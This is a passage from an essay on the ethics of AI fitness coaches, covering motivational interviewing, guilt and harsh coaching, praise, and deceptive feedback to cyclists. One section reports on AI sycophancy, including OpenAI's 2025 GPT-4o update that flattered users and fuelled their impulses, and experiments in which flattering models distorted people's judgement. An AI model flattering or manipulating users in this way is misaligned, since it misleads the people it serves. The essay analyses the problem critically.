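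This is a respectable result for Aimi, though the comparison was with a modestly trained human coach, a member of the research group who had taken a 10-hour online course and a two-day refresher. All the participants were playing an inactive person, and two-thirds of them already met the guidelines for weekly exercise. They had less at stake than a real client when they talked about wanting to change.

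GPTCoach had reflected too little, but several participants thought Aimi reflected too much. One said it repeated his sentences until it "got kind of annoying". Others resented having to work out answers for themselves. When one woman asked for a suggestion, she got it in the form of another question. That isn't very respectful of a person who has just said what she wants, though it may be faithful to the method. Participants' ratings of the three coaches didn't differ significantly.

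WHOOP Coach, a commercial chatbot in the WHOOP fitness tracker's app, instead mainly summarises users' data and answers their questions. For *Give and Take* (2025), Loerakker, Stefanidi and colleagues gave 36 people the tracker for two weeks, with the coach switched on for one week and off for the other. They studied people's experiences through interviews, diaries and chat logs, so the study can't show whether the coach changed how much anyone exercised.

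Most participants were underwhelmed and found the answers generic. Those without a definite goal often didn't know what to ask, whereas an interviewing coach would have started by asking them questions. The people who benefited tended to arrive with a specific question, such as which workout would meet the day's exertion target.

Some users also felt judged. The app told one woman that she had a "sleep debt" of around 15 hours and wouldn't be at top performance that day. "It made me furious. It made me sad," she said. Her complaint was partly about the tracker's vocabulary, which the chatbot repeated. Loerakker and colleagues warn that a coach with this emphasis may steer people towards optimising their performance when they had other goals. WHOOP's app can promote performance as a goal without arguing for it, by measuring it, naming it and reporting it every morning.

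### Whether selective reflection is manipulative

A motivational interviewer also steers the client. Practitioners distinguish change talk, in which clients speak in favour of changing, from sustain talk, in which they speak in favour of staying as they are. As Shenoi and colleagues describe the method, the interviewer tries to bring out change talk and reinforces only that. When a client turns to sustain talk, the interviewer gently brings her back to the gap between what she does now and what she wants.

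In the exchange above, Mara gave two reasons to rest and one to keep going, and the coach reflected all three. It could have replied only, "It really matters to you to get to that start line," which would also have been accurate. Mara might then have said more about the race, the coach could have asked what finishing would mean to her, and a few messages later she might have been setting her alarm. The coach would have led Mara to make the same one-sided argument that appears in the fourth reply.

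One objection to the method is that it steers people covertly, which is arguably worse than steering them openly. If the coach lists four reasons to run, Mara can notice what is missing and object, but if she supplied the reasons herself, she has nobody to disagree with and will probably think of the decision as entirely her own.

On the view that manipulation is hidden influence, the coach is plausibly manipulating Mara whenever she can't tell that it is choosing among her reasons. On the pressure view, nothing is wrong, since she can say no without penalty. The coach hasn't withheld any facts, because Mara knows her shin is sore, but on Noggle's trickery account people should also be attending to whatever matters for the decision. So a human coach who believes the shin matters, and keeps her talking about the finish line so that she won't think about it, is manipulating her with her own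 words.

Practitioners can answer by pointing to the method's own ethics, which Shenoi and colleagues summarise as partnership, acceptance, compassion and empowerment. The interviewer must act as a partner, not an authority. The direction can also be open, since client and interviewer agree on what she wants to change before he draws out her reasons. Beebo likewise begins by explaining the programme and checking that the user wants to take part. Someone who asks for help to stop smoking has little reason to object if the counsellor takes more interest in her reasons for stopping than in her reasons for smoking.

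This answer is good for smoking but works less well for tomorrow's run, because Mara agreed to prepare for a half marathon, not to run on every day in the plan. Resting a sore shin may be the best thing she can do for the race. Whether "my shin hurts" counts as sustain talk depends on how someone has defined the goal. The pain is an obstacle if the goal is to complete the planned runs, but a reason to change the plan if the goal is to reach the start line healthy.

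With software, a developer may settle that definition before the conversation starts. Aimi works from a document that specifies the target behaviour, the intended users and the guidelines to follow. If a client in an exercise session brings up stress at work, the program can classify this as off-topic, acknowledge it and steer back to exercise, even though stress may be the reason she isn't exercising. If she doubts her goal during planning and wants to go in another direction, Aimi returns to the previous stage and tries to build her commitment to the new goal, but none of its four stages ends with a client deciding, for good reasons, to leave things as they are.

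The usual measures of quality don't catch this problem. In the Aimi study, change talk made up a median of 91% of clients' relevant statements with Aimi and 73% with the human coach. The study treats the higher figure as a sign of skill. It may be, but the figure could also rise because a coach changes the subject whenever a client expresses doubt.

Reflecting everything equally wouldn't be a safe alternative. Suppose Mara says she would hate herself for missing a third run. Bloom has a filter that checks Beebo's draft replies and has them rewritten if they endorse guilt or low self-worth as a reason to exercise. Beebo is supposed to offer a kinder view instead. This is selective too, and self-determination theory supports it, since guilt is a poor basis for lasting motivation. A two-sentence reply also can't reflect everything a person has said, so a coach has to choose what to reflect.

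Selective reflection therefore isn't manipulative in itself, but it becomes so when it hides a reason that should affect the decision. Reminding Mara why she entered the race is fair if she is only discouraged, but not if the coach uses the reminder to make her disregard her shin. When the coach has no good grounds for preferring either choice, it should ask for her reasons on both sides.

The coach could also tell her what it is doing: "You asked me to help you get to this race, so I'll keep coming back to why you wanted to. Say so if you'd rather talk through both sides." The method would probably still be mostly as useful after this disclosure, whereas false praise would not. Developers could test for the problem by giving a coach the same conversation several times, changing only the user's reason for resting, and seeing which reasons it takes up. Bloom's safety tests cover part of this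 because they include replies to users who may be in pain or at risk of injury, but they don't cover someone who is just tired of running and wants an evening off.

### Chatbots that support autonomy

Some researchers think that expert design can address most of these worries. Radboud University's *How a chatbot can give (ethical) advice on how to quit smoking* describes the doctoral research of computer scientist Erkan Başar, who built counselling chatbots based on motivational interviewing. Başar argues that general chatbots are unsuitable for this work because companies design them to keep users engaged, which in health matters can lead to manipulation or harm. He recommends chatbots for particular topics, with conversations that follow strategies set by professionals, a structure he says "ensures ethical guidance".

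Structure makes a coach more likely to ask before advising, and GPTCoach, which uses prompt chains, followed the method more closely than GPT-4 did without them. But structure can also take control away from the user, even when experts wrote the script to support autonomy. In Bloom, the fixed sequence of topics meant that Beebo led the conversation, and Jörke and colleagues worry that this limited people's agency. As the questions became repetitive, many users began giving one-word answers. When the researchers tried removing the sequence, the coach adapted better to the person but strayed from the conversation's purpose.

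Language that supports autonomy can also serve a company's interests. *Autonomy‐Supportive AI, Intimacy Gains, and Authenticity Loss* (2026) examines its use with consumers through a field rollout, a user panel and an experiment with 207 people. When people perceived more support for their autonomy, they felt closer to the AI, but beyond a certain point it also seemed less authentic to them. A company might reasonably conclude that it should use such language in moderation to build customer relationships, but this gives customers no more choice than before. "It's completely up to you" is considerate if Mara can then rest without hearing about it again. If the coach sends a reminder at six the next morning whatever she decides, the sentence has only made her feel better about a choice the coach was going to ignore.

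Başar's contrast between expert structure and engagement also leaves out coaches that have both. A company could keep all 11 of GPTCoach's strategies and train the program to pick whichever one keeps people in the app longest. An expert coder might still see each reply as good motivational interviewing, but the replies would be manipulative on Klenk's account, like reminders that designers send only to keep people using an app.

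## Guilt, shame, fear and anger as motivators

Some people in the GPTCoach and Bloom studies wanted a harder push than a coach using motivational interviewing would give them. Many human coaches do push harder. A coach who shouts, sulks or brings up old failures may well get more work out of an athlete that day, and sport psychologists have spent about two decades studying the later effects on athletes.

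### How pressure produces effort

A controlling coach motivates athletes by making them afraid of punishment or of losing his approval. Intimidation does this openly. For example, a player may turn up on time because she expects to be told off in public if she's late. Conditional regard is less obvious. The coach is warm to an athlete when she trains hard and cool when she doesn't, so she has to keep earning his approval. After a while she may judge herself by the same rule and feel worthless after a bad session, whether or not he noticed it. This is called introjected regulation, and it explains how guilt can make someone train even when no coach is there.

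According to self-determination theory, getting effort this way undermines the three basic needs. *Relationships between Controlling Interpersonal Coaching Style, Basic Psychological Need Thwarting, and Burnout* (Morales-Sánchez, Crespillo-Jurado and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a need that goes unmet from one that someone actively thwarts, which is more threatening. A coach who never asks a runner what she thinks does little for her autonomy, while one who tells her that only quitters need rest days makes her feel pushed around. People feel lonely and shut out when their need for relatedness is thwarted, and they feel they have failed when their need for competence is thwarted.

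Athletes who live with this for long enough may burn out. Researchers define burnout as a combination of physical and emotional exhaustion, a reduced sense of accomplishment, and a loss of regard for the sport. Yuan, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Organizational stressors and athlete burnout in elite soccer players* that burnout lasts longer than the tiredness after a hard match.

### Surveys of athletes

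Most of the evidence for this account comes from questionnaires that athletes fill in once. *The Relationship between Perceived Coaching Behaviors, Competitive Trait Anxiety, and Athlete Burnout* (Cho, Choi and Kim, 2019) surveyed 368 college athletes in Korea. Those who described their coaches as more controlling reported more burnout and slightly more anxiety about competing. Autonomy support was associated with less burnout but had no clear link with anxiety.

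It isn't clear which kind of pressure does the most damage. Morales-Sánchez and colleagues surveyed 103 boys at a Spanish football club and found that conditional regard contributed most to the link between a controlling coach and thwarted needs. In the Korean survey, athletes were more anxious if their coaches intimidated them or intruded on the rest of their lives, but conditional regard was not linked to anxiety. The two studies measured different outcomes, so both results could be right.

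Yuan and colleagues surveyed 513 elite players at a Chinese sports university. Players who faced more organisational stress, such as unclear roles or uncertain selection, reported more burnout and more frustration of their psychological needs. Players with autonomy-supportive coaches reported only slightly less of this frustration, which suggests that such coaching can't fully make up for a badly run programme.

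Like the surveys of supportive coaching, these can't show causation, since exhausted athletes may judge their coaches more harshly. A Canadian study gathered richer data by combining daily diaries from 72 student-athletes with measurements of heart rate variability, which indicates how the body responds to stress. In announcing the results, the University of Surrey claimed that coaches who micromanage and belittle athletes fuel stress and burnout, but daily observation doesn't establish causation either.

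Pressure from a coach may do more harm when the coach is also warm, although some coaches believe that warmth prevents the harm. *Does a closer coach-athlete bond buffer or exacerbate* (2025) surveyed 179 volleyball players and found that, when players saw their coach as at least moderately warm, more controlling behaviour went with worse self-rated performance and more anxiety. The researchers suggest that athletes who are close to a coach feel an inner pressure to obey him, even when they don't accept what he asks. This is again a single survey, but it is particularly relevant to AI coaches because developers usually make them friendly, and a guilt message may hurt more when it comes from a coach that has been kind for three months.

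The largest body of data concerns supportive coaching. *Autonomy support in sport and exercise settings* (Mossman, Slemp and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from 131 samples with 38,844 people. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that two things always rise together, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they are unrelated. Mossman and colleagues call correlations from about 0.15 small, from 0.25 moderate and from 0.35 strong.

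| What the studies measured | Correlation with a coach's autonomy support |
|---|---|
| General well-being | 0.48 |
| Autonomous motivation | 0.39 |
| Physical activity | 0.27 |
| Performance and achievement | 0.21 |
| Introjected motivation (guilt, shame, self-esteem) | 0.16 |
| External motivation | −0.01 |
| Burnout | −0.27 |
| Controlling behaviour by the same coach | −0.37 |

The last row shows that support and control aren't simply opposites. Many athletes evidently have coaches who explain their decisions and offer choices but also shout. More surprisingly, athletes with supportive coaches reported slightly more introjected motivation. Studies varied a lot on this point, but supportive coaching doesn't free people from guilt.

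The link with performance is small and comes from only 15 studies. A newer meta-analysis, *Basic Psychological Need Support, Need Satisfaction, and Autonomous Motivation in Coach-Athlete Relationships* (2025), includes 102 studies but also covers only supportive coaching. The pooled evidence is therefore much stronger on what accompanies good coaching than on the effects of harsh coaching.

### The Paralympic trial

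In *Giving and receiving autonomy support in a high-stakes sport context*, Cheon, Reeve and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 33 coaches and their 64 athletes, from 10 sports, to two groups before the 2012 London Paralympics. Coaches in one group received help in adopting a more autonomy-supportive style. The researchers expected the other coaches to become more controlling as the Games approached, because high stakes put pressure on coaches too.

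Motivation, engagement and functioning got worse on every measure for both coaches and athletes in the control group, but generally held steady in the trained group. Athletes with trained coaches also won significantly more medals.

This is the best evidence that coaches can stop pressuring athletes without hurting results. But 64 athletes is a very small sample for comparing medals, and chance could easily have put more of the favourites in one group. The trial also compared coaches trained in autonomy support with coaches who hadn't had that training, and nobody told the second group to be harsh. It shows that the training probably helps, but it doesn't directly show that anger or guilt would have led to fewer medals.

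*Embracing Excellence* (2024), an interview study with Olympic and Paralympic athletes and coaches, is more sceptical. It accepts that positive coaching can make athletes more satisfied and keep them in sport, but says that nobody has yet connected it with high-performance results. That overlooks the Paralympic trial, although a single small trial is not strong evidence. The study adds that coaches whose jobs depend on winning will be reluctant to change until someone shows them that gentler methods produce wins.

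### Half-time talks

The best-known evidence in favour of harshness comes from basketball. In 1996, research assistants taped the half-time talks of 23 high-school and college teams near Berkeley, California. *Leadership in the Locker Room* (Staw, DeCelles and de Goey, 2019) analysed 304 of these talks. Other assistants rated how much anger, disappointment, unhappiness or other unpleasant feeling each coach showed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared these ratings with second-half scores, allowing for the half-time score and both teams' records.

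Teams tended to have better second halves after more unpleasant talks, up to an estimated peak of 4.11 on the unpleasantness scale, and worse ones beyond it. At the lower end, each extra point on the scale was associated with about seven more points in the team's favour. The average talk scored only 1.88, so very few coaches can have been harsh enough to pass the peak. Pleasant talks were associated with worse second halves.

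Staw and colleagues explain the curve by what players pay attention to. Players may not notice mild displeasure, but they take stronger displeasure as a sign that something needs fixing. When the coach is in a rage, their attention shifts to the coach.

The shape of the curve is uncertain. At ordinary levels of unpleasantness its slope wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers accept that the pattern may hold only at the extremes. In a follow-up experiment, 283 people with experience of school or college sport each heard 75 seconds of one of three real talks by the same coach. Those who heard the harshest talk expected less effort from the team than those who heard the middle one, but there was no clear difference between the middle and mildest talks. The harshest clip was only about one standard deviation above the average talk, or roughly 2.5 on the scale, and in the real games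 the curve was still rising at that level. The point at which anger backfires therefore seems to depend heavily on who is listening, and players who know their coach may react less strongly to a harsh talk than strangers do.

The basketball data also can't show that the talks caused the better scores. Coaches are likely to be angriest when a team is playing below its ability, and such a team will often improve whatever anyone says to it. Adjusting for the half-time score removes some of this problem, but a coach may know things the score doesn't reflect, such as that his best shooter has been missing shots she normally makes.

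The ratings also captured the coach's mood but not how he used it. "You've stopped defending and I'm fed up with it", which tells players what to change, could easily get the same score as "You're an embarrassment", which attacks their worth. The study therefore gives some support to showing displeasure but almost none to shaming people.

A laboratory study by van Knippenberg, van Knippenberg, Damen and colleagues fits this distinction. Leaders displayed either anger or happiness to four-person teams. Teams whose members had a strong desire to understand things thoroughly performed better under an angry leader, because they inferred that their work wasn't good enough, while the other teams did better under a happy one. If anger helps by conveying information, a coach might get much of the benefit by calmly saying what went wrong.

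### If harshness wins games

Even if an angry talk sometimes wins a game, the win doesn't by itself excuse the method, just as getting a lot of people to exercise wouldn't excuse a false cancer scare.

An AI coach should also aim for a different kind of success than a better second half. A basketball coach needs a little more effort for the rest of the game from players who can't easily leave at half-time, whereas Mara can delete her app at any moment and needs to be still running next year. Staw and colleagues looked only at short-term effects, so their study can't show whether the harshest talks, even when they helped the team that day, made players more likely to quit before the next season.

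In the DW interview *How negativity motivates players*, De Goey said the research was "not a license to be a jerk" and warned managers not to show their frustration every time. Software that repeats whatever worked last time would go against this advice by sending a user another angry message after one led to a logged run.

### Shame from fitness apps

Companion apps sometimes use guilt to keep people from saying goodbye, but an app can also shame its users without sending guilt messages. Researchers at University College London and Loughborough University found many examples in posts on X (Sheen, Porter and colleagues, *Living well?*, 2025). They collected 58,881 posts about five of the highest-earning fitness apps, including MyFitnessPal and Strava, and kept the 13,799 that contained negative language. They used software to sort these into topics, then read 20 typical posts from each.

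One person who was reminded to record dinner didn't want to, "bc I'm ashamed I just ate dominos". The reminder contained no criticism, but a daily target and a permanent record were enough to make a routine request feel like an accusation. Another recorded their food for 97 days, missed one, and saw the count go back to zero. After a disappointing result, one user went back to eating biscuit spread from the jar. Another looked at what they had eaten for lunch and decided to go to the gym, feeling miserable.

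So shame got at least one person to exercise. Sheen and colleagues worry that people who act on such feelings are losing their own reasons for wanting to be healthy. They cite a study by Etkin in which measuring an activity led people to do more of it but enjoy it less.

The study deliberately selected negative posts, so it can't show how common any of this is. Many of the posts were jokes. Over 60% were about MyFitnessPal, so they are better evidence about recording food than about running, and the study wasn't about conversational coaches. Still, people who felt ashamed avoided recording what they had eaten, which suggests a problem for any coach that relies on what users tell it. If Mara expects to be told off, she may stop mentioning missed runs, and then she probably won't mention her shin either.

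Polite wording won't necessarily prevent this. *Conceptualising an Initial Design Space for Guidance in Digital Physical Activity Support* (2026) recommends that designers consider tone, timing and persistence together, and ask whether all three suit the user's current state. "Ready for your run?" is harmless at seven in the morning but becomes nagging by the fourth repetition.

### Harsh AI coaches

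Two small studies have asked people what they think of AI coaches with harsher personalities. *GymBuddy* (Eska, Hensche and colleagues, 2026) describes a fitness chatbot with four personas. Three each supported one of the three basic needs, and the fourth was controlling. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, 14 people took part, and they generally preferred the personas that supported autonomy and competence. The study is too small to show which style would suit most people, or whether the one they liked would keep them exercising.

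In *Characteristics and perceived suitability of artificial intelligence-driven sports coaches*, Dindorf, Dully and colleagues (2025) created six coaches with GPT-4. They asked 212 adults who took part in sport, recruited through German sports clubs, to read a conversation between each coach and a user who wanted motivation because their training had been going badly. Participants rated how much they would want each coach for their own training on a scale from 1 to 5.

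| AI coach | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Former professional cyclist who analyses training data | 3.68 |
| Calm mindfulness coach | 3.57 |
| Former elite cyclist who uses affirmation and visualisation | 3.51 |
| Former soldier who relies on drills and discipline | 3.34 |
| Reflective coach with a sense of humour | 3.15 |
| Former top runner who tells jokes | 2.15 |

The former soldier did fairly well and was far more popular than the joker. People with a strong fear of failure rated him lower than people with little fear did, but they also gave lower ratings to the data analyst, the calm mindfulness coach and the reflective humorist, and the differences were larger for the analyst and the humorist. They seem to have been warier of several AI coaches, and the study offers little reason to think that harshness caused the soldier's lower ratings.

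The soldier wasn't very harsh, either. His instructions called for a firm tone and short, direct language, but the developers also told all six coaches to use emojis and sound friendly. Nothing in his description involved guilt or a threat to withdraw approval. Participants only read his messages and never had to explain a missed run to him. The ratings show that a fair number of people like the idea of a strict coach, but not how they would feel about one in week ten.

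### Choosing to be shouted at

A user who picks a drill sergeant from a menu has agreed to bluntness, as Mara would have if she had asked for pressure in January. But she can't tell from the name and picture that the coach will turn cold after a bad week or bring up her past failures whenever she hesitates. Research on controlling coaches is largely about methods like these. A developer could help her make a more informed choice by showing her beforehand what the coach would say on a day when she had let herself down. Unless she has seen that and still wants it, she hasn't consented to attacks on her worth.

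People may also choose a harsh coach for bad reasons. A runner who already drives herself with guilt might pick the drill sergeant persona because it sounds like the voice in her head. Dindorf and colleagues found no sign that people who fear failure are especially drawn to it, but some surely will be. They also mention research linking controlling coaches to greater fear of failure, so the persona could make these people's fear worse.

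For this reason, letting users choose a harsh persona on the first day isn't enough. *Understanding the Role of Healthy Eating and Fitness Mobile Apps* discusses young people who feel controlled or driven by such apps. One expert in the paper suggests that users should ask themselves whether they are checking the app because they want to, or out of anxiety and habit. After a few weeks, a coach could ask a similar question of anyone using a harsh persona, preferably not right after a missed run, when they may feel that they deserve the treatment. Changing to a gentler coach should take one tap, and the harsh persona shouldn't comment on the change.

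In any case, consent affects only whether the coach wrongs her. She could agree to every harsh message and still burn out.

### Mara's guilt message

The second of the seven replies was, "That would be three in a row. You promised yourself you wouldn't do this again." The first sentence is true and relevant, and a good coach might say it. The second shifts from Mara's training to her character. The word "again" implies that two missed runs are part of a habit of letting herself down. Mentioning a promise also makes it harder for her to give a good reason for skipping the run, because resting a sore shin now counts as breaking her word. If she only signed up for a training plan and never made such a promise, the coach is making her feel guilty about something it invented.

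The coach sends this message without knowing why she wants to skip the run. If she is injured, guilt may get her to run when she shouldn't. If she is already ashamed of the runs she has missed, guilt makes the shame worse, and she may run tomorrow or mute the app. If the plan bores her, she will get through one more dull run and be just as bored on Thursday. Guilt helps her only if nothing is wrong and she would be glad afterwards that she went, and then a reminder of why she entered the race would probably work too.

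The message is manipulative because it uses her fear of being a quitter to get a decision from her before the coach has found out whether that decision is sensible. Sending it once to a healthy runner is a small wrong, but sending it every time she hesitates becomes the kind of coaching that athletes in the surveys associate with burnout. Her months of friendly conversation with the coach may make such messages harder to dismiss.

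A strict coach doesn't need the second sentence. "That would be three in a row. Are you hurt, or do you just not feel like it?" is blunt enough for anyone who has asked for a drill sergeant, and it gives her a chance to mention the shin. If she says she just doesn't feel like it, the coach can push her by saying, "Then go for twenty minutes, and turn back if you still hate it."

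## Praise, flattery and false feedback

Most people would rather hear praise than be made to feel guilty, and praise seems safer. When a coach tells a runner, "You held the same pace on all six hills," he tells her what she did well, rewards her with his approval, and shows her that he values steady pacing. Praise doesn't always do all three well. If he praises everything, he gives her many small rewards but no information. If he praises her talent, he may be right about it and still leave her worrying about how to keep his good opinion.

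### Praise for ability and praise for effort

The best-known experiments on what people infer from praise are in Mueller and Dweck (1998), *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*. In the first experiment, 128 American children aged 10 to 12 each spent four minutes on a set of ten pattern puzzles. The experimenter told every child that they had done very well. She added "You must be smart at these problems" for some children and "You must have worked hard at these problems" for others, and said nothing more to a third group. The children then tried a much harder set, after which the experimenter told them they had done a lot worse, and they finished with a set as easy as the first.

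| | Praised for intelligence | Praised for effort | No added praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred puzzles that would make them look good to ones they would learn from | 67% | 8% | About half |
| Wanted to take the puzzles home after failing (6-point scale) | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Enjoyed the puzzles after failing (6-point scale) | 4.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Change in puzzles solved between the first set and the last | −0.9 | +1.2 | +0.1 |

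Mueller and Dweck attribute the difference to how the children had learned to interpret their scores. If a high score means that you are smart, a low score means that you aren't, and there is little you can do about it. Consistent with this, the children praised for their intelligence blamed their failure more on a lack of ability, while those praised for their hard work blamed it more on a lack of effort.

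The harm to enjoyment and persistence appeared only after the children failed. In a second study, 51 children answered the same questions straight after the praise, and the three groups were equally happy with the puzzles and keen to continue. But the children praised for intelligence already preferred puzzles that would make them look good. A developer who checked only how users felt just after a compliment would therefore miss the problem.

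The children solved an average of 5.2 of the 7.9 puzzles they attempted, but the experimenter told all of them that they had got at least 80% right. She explained afterwards that the hard puzzles were meant for older children, and made sure they left feeling proud of what they had done.

Dweck later wrote, in ASCD's *The Perils and Promises of Praise*, that praising intelligence gives students a short burst of pride and then "a long string of negative consequences". That is a broad claim to base on experiments in which children spent a few minutes with a stranger. Progress Focused's *Mueller & Dweck (1998) Classic Study* (2020), though sympathetic to the research, accepts that some criticisms of it are largely justified. Yue Li and Timothy Bates tested the underlying theory in three studies of Chinese schoolchildren, published in 2019, and found little support for it. Mueller and Dweck's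 experiments give a coach a reason to prefer praise for effort, but they don't show that telling a runner "You're a natural" once will do lasting harm.

The strength of praise can also matter. In a 2014 experiment, Eddie Brummelman and colleagues had children copy a Van Gogh painting. Some then received a note, supposedly from a professional painter, calling their drawing either "beautiful" or "incredibly beautiful", while others received no praise. After the inflated praise, children with low self-esteem chose easier pictures to copy next, whereas children with high self-esteem chose harder ones. Insecure children probably took "incredibly beautiful" as a standard they didn't expect to meet again. Brummelman and colleagues also found that adults tend to give inflated praise to children with low self-esteem. A coach who responds to a runner's self-doubt with bigger compliments may be making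 the same mistake, although nobody has shown that adults in training react as these children did.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic described it in 2024 as a "general behavior of AI assistants" and thought human preferences were probably part of the cause.

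Developers usually finish training a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the developer scores them using one or more signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If one signal is users' approval, and users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, agreeable answers score slightly higher on average, and over many rounds the model becomes more agreeable, even though nobody at the company asked for flattery. Runners who give a thumbs-up to "Amazing week!" and a thumbs-down to "You've missed two runs" would push an AI coach in this direction.

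This appears to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time, that the company began releasing on 24 April. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

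Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it chose the latter. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy and to let such problems block a launch. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It also admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

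This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up data contributed. But it explains why the trial with users gave no warning. People liked the flattery, so asking them whether they liked the model could not reveal the problem. A company that chooses between versions of an AI coach by asking runners which one they prefer could easily make the same mistake.

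### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. These models were of the GPT-4o generation and have since been replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much a coach released this year would flatter. The experiments on how people respond to flattery should stay relevant for longer.

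In one experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version to endorse the person's behaviour and another to disapprove of it. People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

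The effects on judgement were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict. Cheng and colleagues also found that about 75% of participants given disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person, compared with 50% of those given flattering advice.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Without one, it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from disapproval. The researchers also measured people's intentions only immediately afterwards, so the results don't show whether anyone later made up with a friend.

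Training plans differ from quarrels, but coaches also have to tell people when they are wrong. Suppose Mara proposes to make up for her two missed runs by doing both on Saturday, before Sunday's long run. Replying "Love the commitment!" would be worse than an empty compliment, because it would endorse a plan that could injure her. Cheng said in the Stanford University (2026) announcement that AI advice doesn't give people "tough love" by default. The Bloom user who complained that Beebo accepted whatever he proposed had noticed something similar.

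Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the advice. A warm, informal reply and a neutral, machine-like one had about the same effect on people's judgement when both endorsed the same behaviour. Making a coach sound colder is therefore unlikely to fix its sycophancy. A coach can also stay friendly while telling Mara that two runs on Saturday is a bad idea.

### Users who know that it is flattery

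Some people enjoy a chatbot's praise without believing it, much as they might enjoy a birthday card with a generic verse. One woman, Claire, told the journalist Becca Caddy for TechRadar's *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'* that she finds ChatGPT too sycophantic to trust. She enjoys its approval anyway, "even as I'm rolling my eyes". Another woman, revising for a master's exam three weeks after her father died, found that Claude gave her the right mixture of grief counselling and exam preparation. It would be condescending to tell these women that the software has tricked them.

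This is a good defence of warmth, but not of all praise. Claire can dismiss "What a brilliant question!" because she knows roughly how seriously to take it. But a runner relies on her coach to know whether "Your easy pace has improved by eight seconds a kilometre since January" is true. She can't correct for flattery there unless she checks the figures herself, and if she has to do that, she has little need for the coach.

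Knowing about flattery may not protect people much either. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers behind the sycophancy experiments, says in Fortune (2026) that it affects even users who recognise it. The closest published test compared only participants who believed the advice came from a person with those who believed it came from an AI. The second group trusted the advice less, but flattery changed their judgement just as much. Knowing that advice comes from an AI isn't the same as recognising it as flattery, though, and many participants described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

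The pleasure can also wear off. Everyone Caddy interviewed who had relied heavily on a chatbot through a difficult period eventually found its validation hollow or exaggerated. One woman, Abbey, who used ChatGPT to cope with a difficult manager, lost faith in it when she pasted in a conversation and it mistakenly took her manager's side as enthusiastically as it had taken hers. A journalist sought out this handful of people, so their accounts can't show how common such disappointment is. But they suggest a practical problem with overpraising: once a runner learns that her coach calls every run fantastic, she can't use its praise to tell which runs really were.

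### False feedback that makes cyclists faster

The strongest case for lying to an athlete is that it sometimes works. In *Effects of Deception on Exercise Performance*, Stone, Thomas and colleagues (2012) had nine trained cyclists ride 4,000 metres on a stationary bike as fast as they could. On two later visits, each man raced an on-screen rider that supposedly reproduced his earlier effort. It did on one visit, but on the other the researchers had secretly raised its power output by 2%.

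The men took an average of 361.6 seconds alone, 358.9 against the accurate rival and 355.4 against the false one. They were therefore 1.7% faster against the false rival than alone, and 1.0% faster than against the accurate one. Stone and colleagues point out that about 1% separates gold from silver in elite races of this kind. They think cyclists hold some energy back even in an all-out effort, and that these men used some of that reserve because they believed they had already ridden at the rival's pace.

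This deception works only within limits. In *Exploring the performance reserve*, Stone, Thomas and colleagues (2017) repeated it with ten cyclists, using two versions of the lie. The cyclists rode 1.03% faster than their baseline against a rival with 2% more power, but showed no significant gain against one with 5% more.

In the 2012 experiment, there was also no group that raced a faster rival knowing it was faster. *Improvements in Cycling Time Trial Performance Are Not Sustained* (Jones, Williams and colleagues, 2016) added this comparison. Seventeen cyclists raced over 16.1 kilometres against a rival 2% faster than their own best ride. The researchers told nine of them the truth and the other eight that the rival exactly matched their best ride. The informed group improved by 16 seconds and the deceived group by 18, a difference that could easily be chance. An earlier experiment by Jones's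 group, *Deception has no acute or residual effect on cycling time trial performance* (2015), compared a secretly faster rival with an accurate one. It found that the deception did not make riders faster, but only the deceived riders felt worse and reported more exertion than when they rode alone.

Before the last ride in the 2016 study, the researchers told the deceived men that the rival had been faster than their own best ride. When the men rode alone again, they were no faster than at the start, so learning this gave them no lasting benefit.

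Another group got a different result. In *Using deception to establish a reproducible improvement in 4-km cycling time trial* (2016), 14 cyclists raced a rival with 2% more power than their baseline, and the researchers revealed the deception 24 hours before the final ride. The riders kept their gain of about 2.1%. However, the rival was still on the screen, so they may simply have been racing it again. In a commentary with the same title, Shei, Adamic and colleagues (2017) argue that this can explain only part of the improvement. They add that a rival 2% faster needs roughly 5.8% more power, so the deception Jones and colleagues used may have been too large to help.

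The meta-analysis *Effect of Environmental and Feedback Interventions on Pacing Profiles in Cycling* found that deceptive feedback improved performance. But it can't settle the disagreement, because it drew on studies by both groups in which every deceived rider also had a rival to chase. A small lie may improve performance on a short ride by about 1%. Much of the benefit, and perhaps all of it over longer distances, comes from having a rival, which a coach can provide honestly.

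### The risk of overexertion

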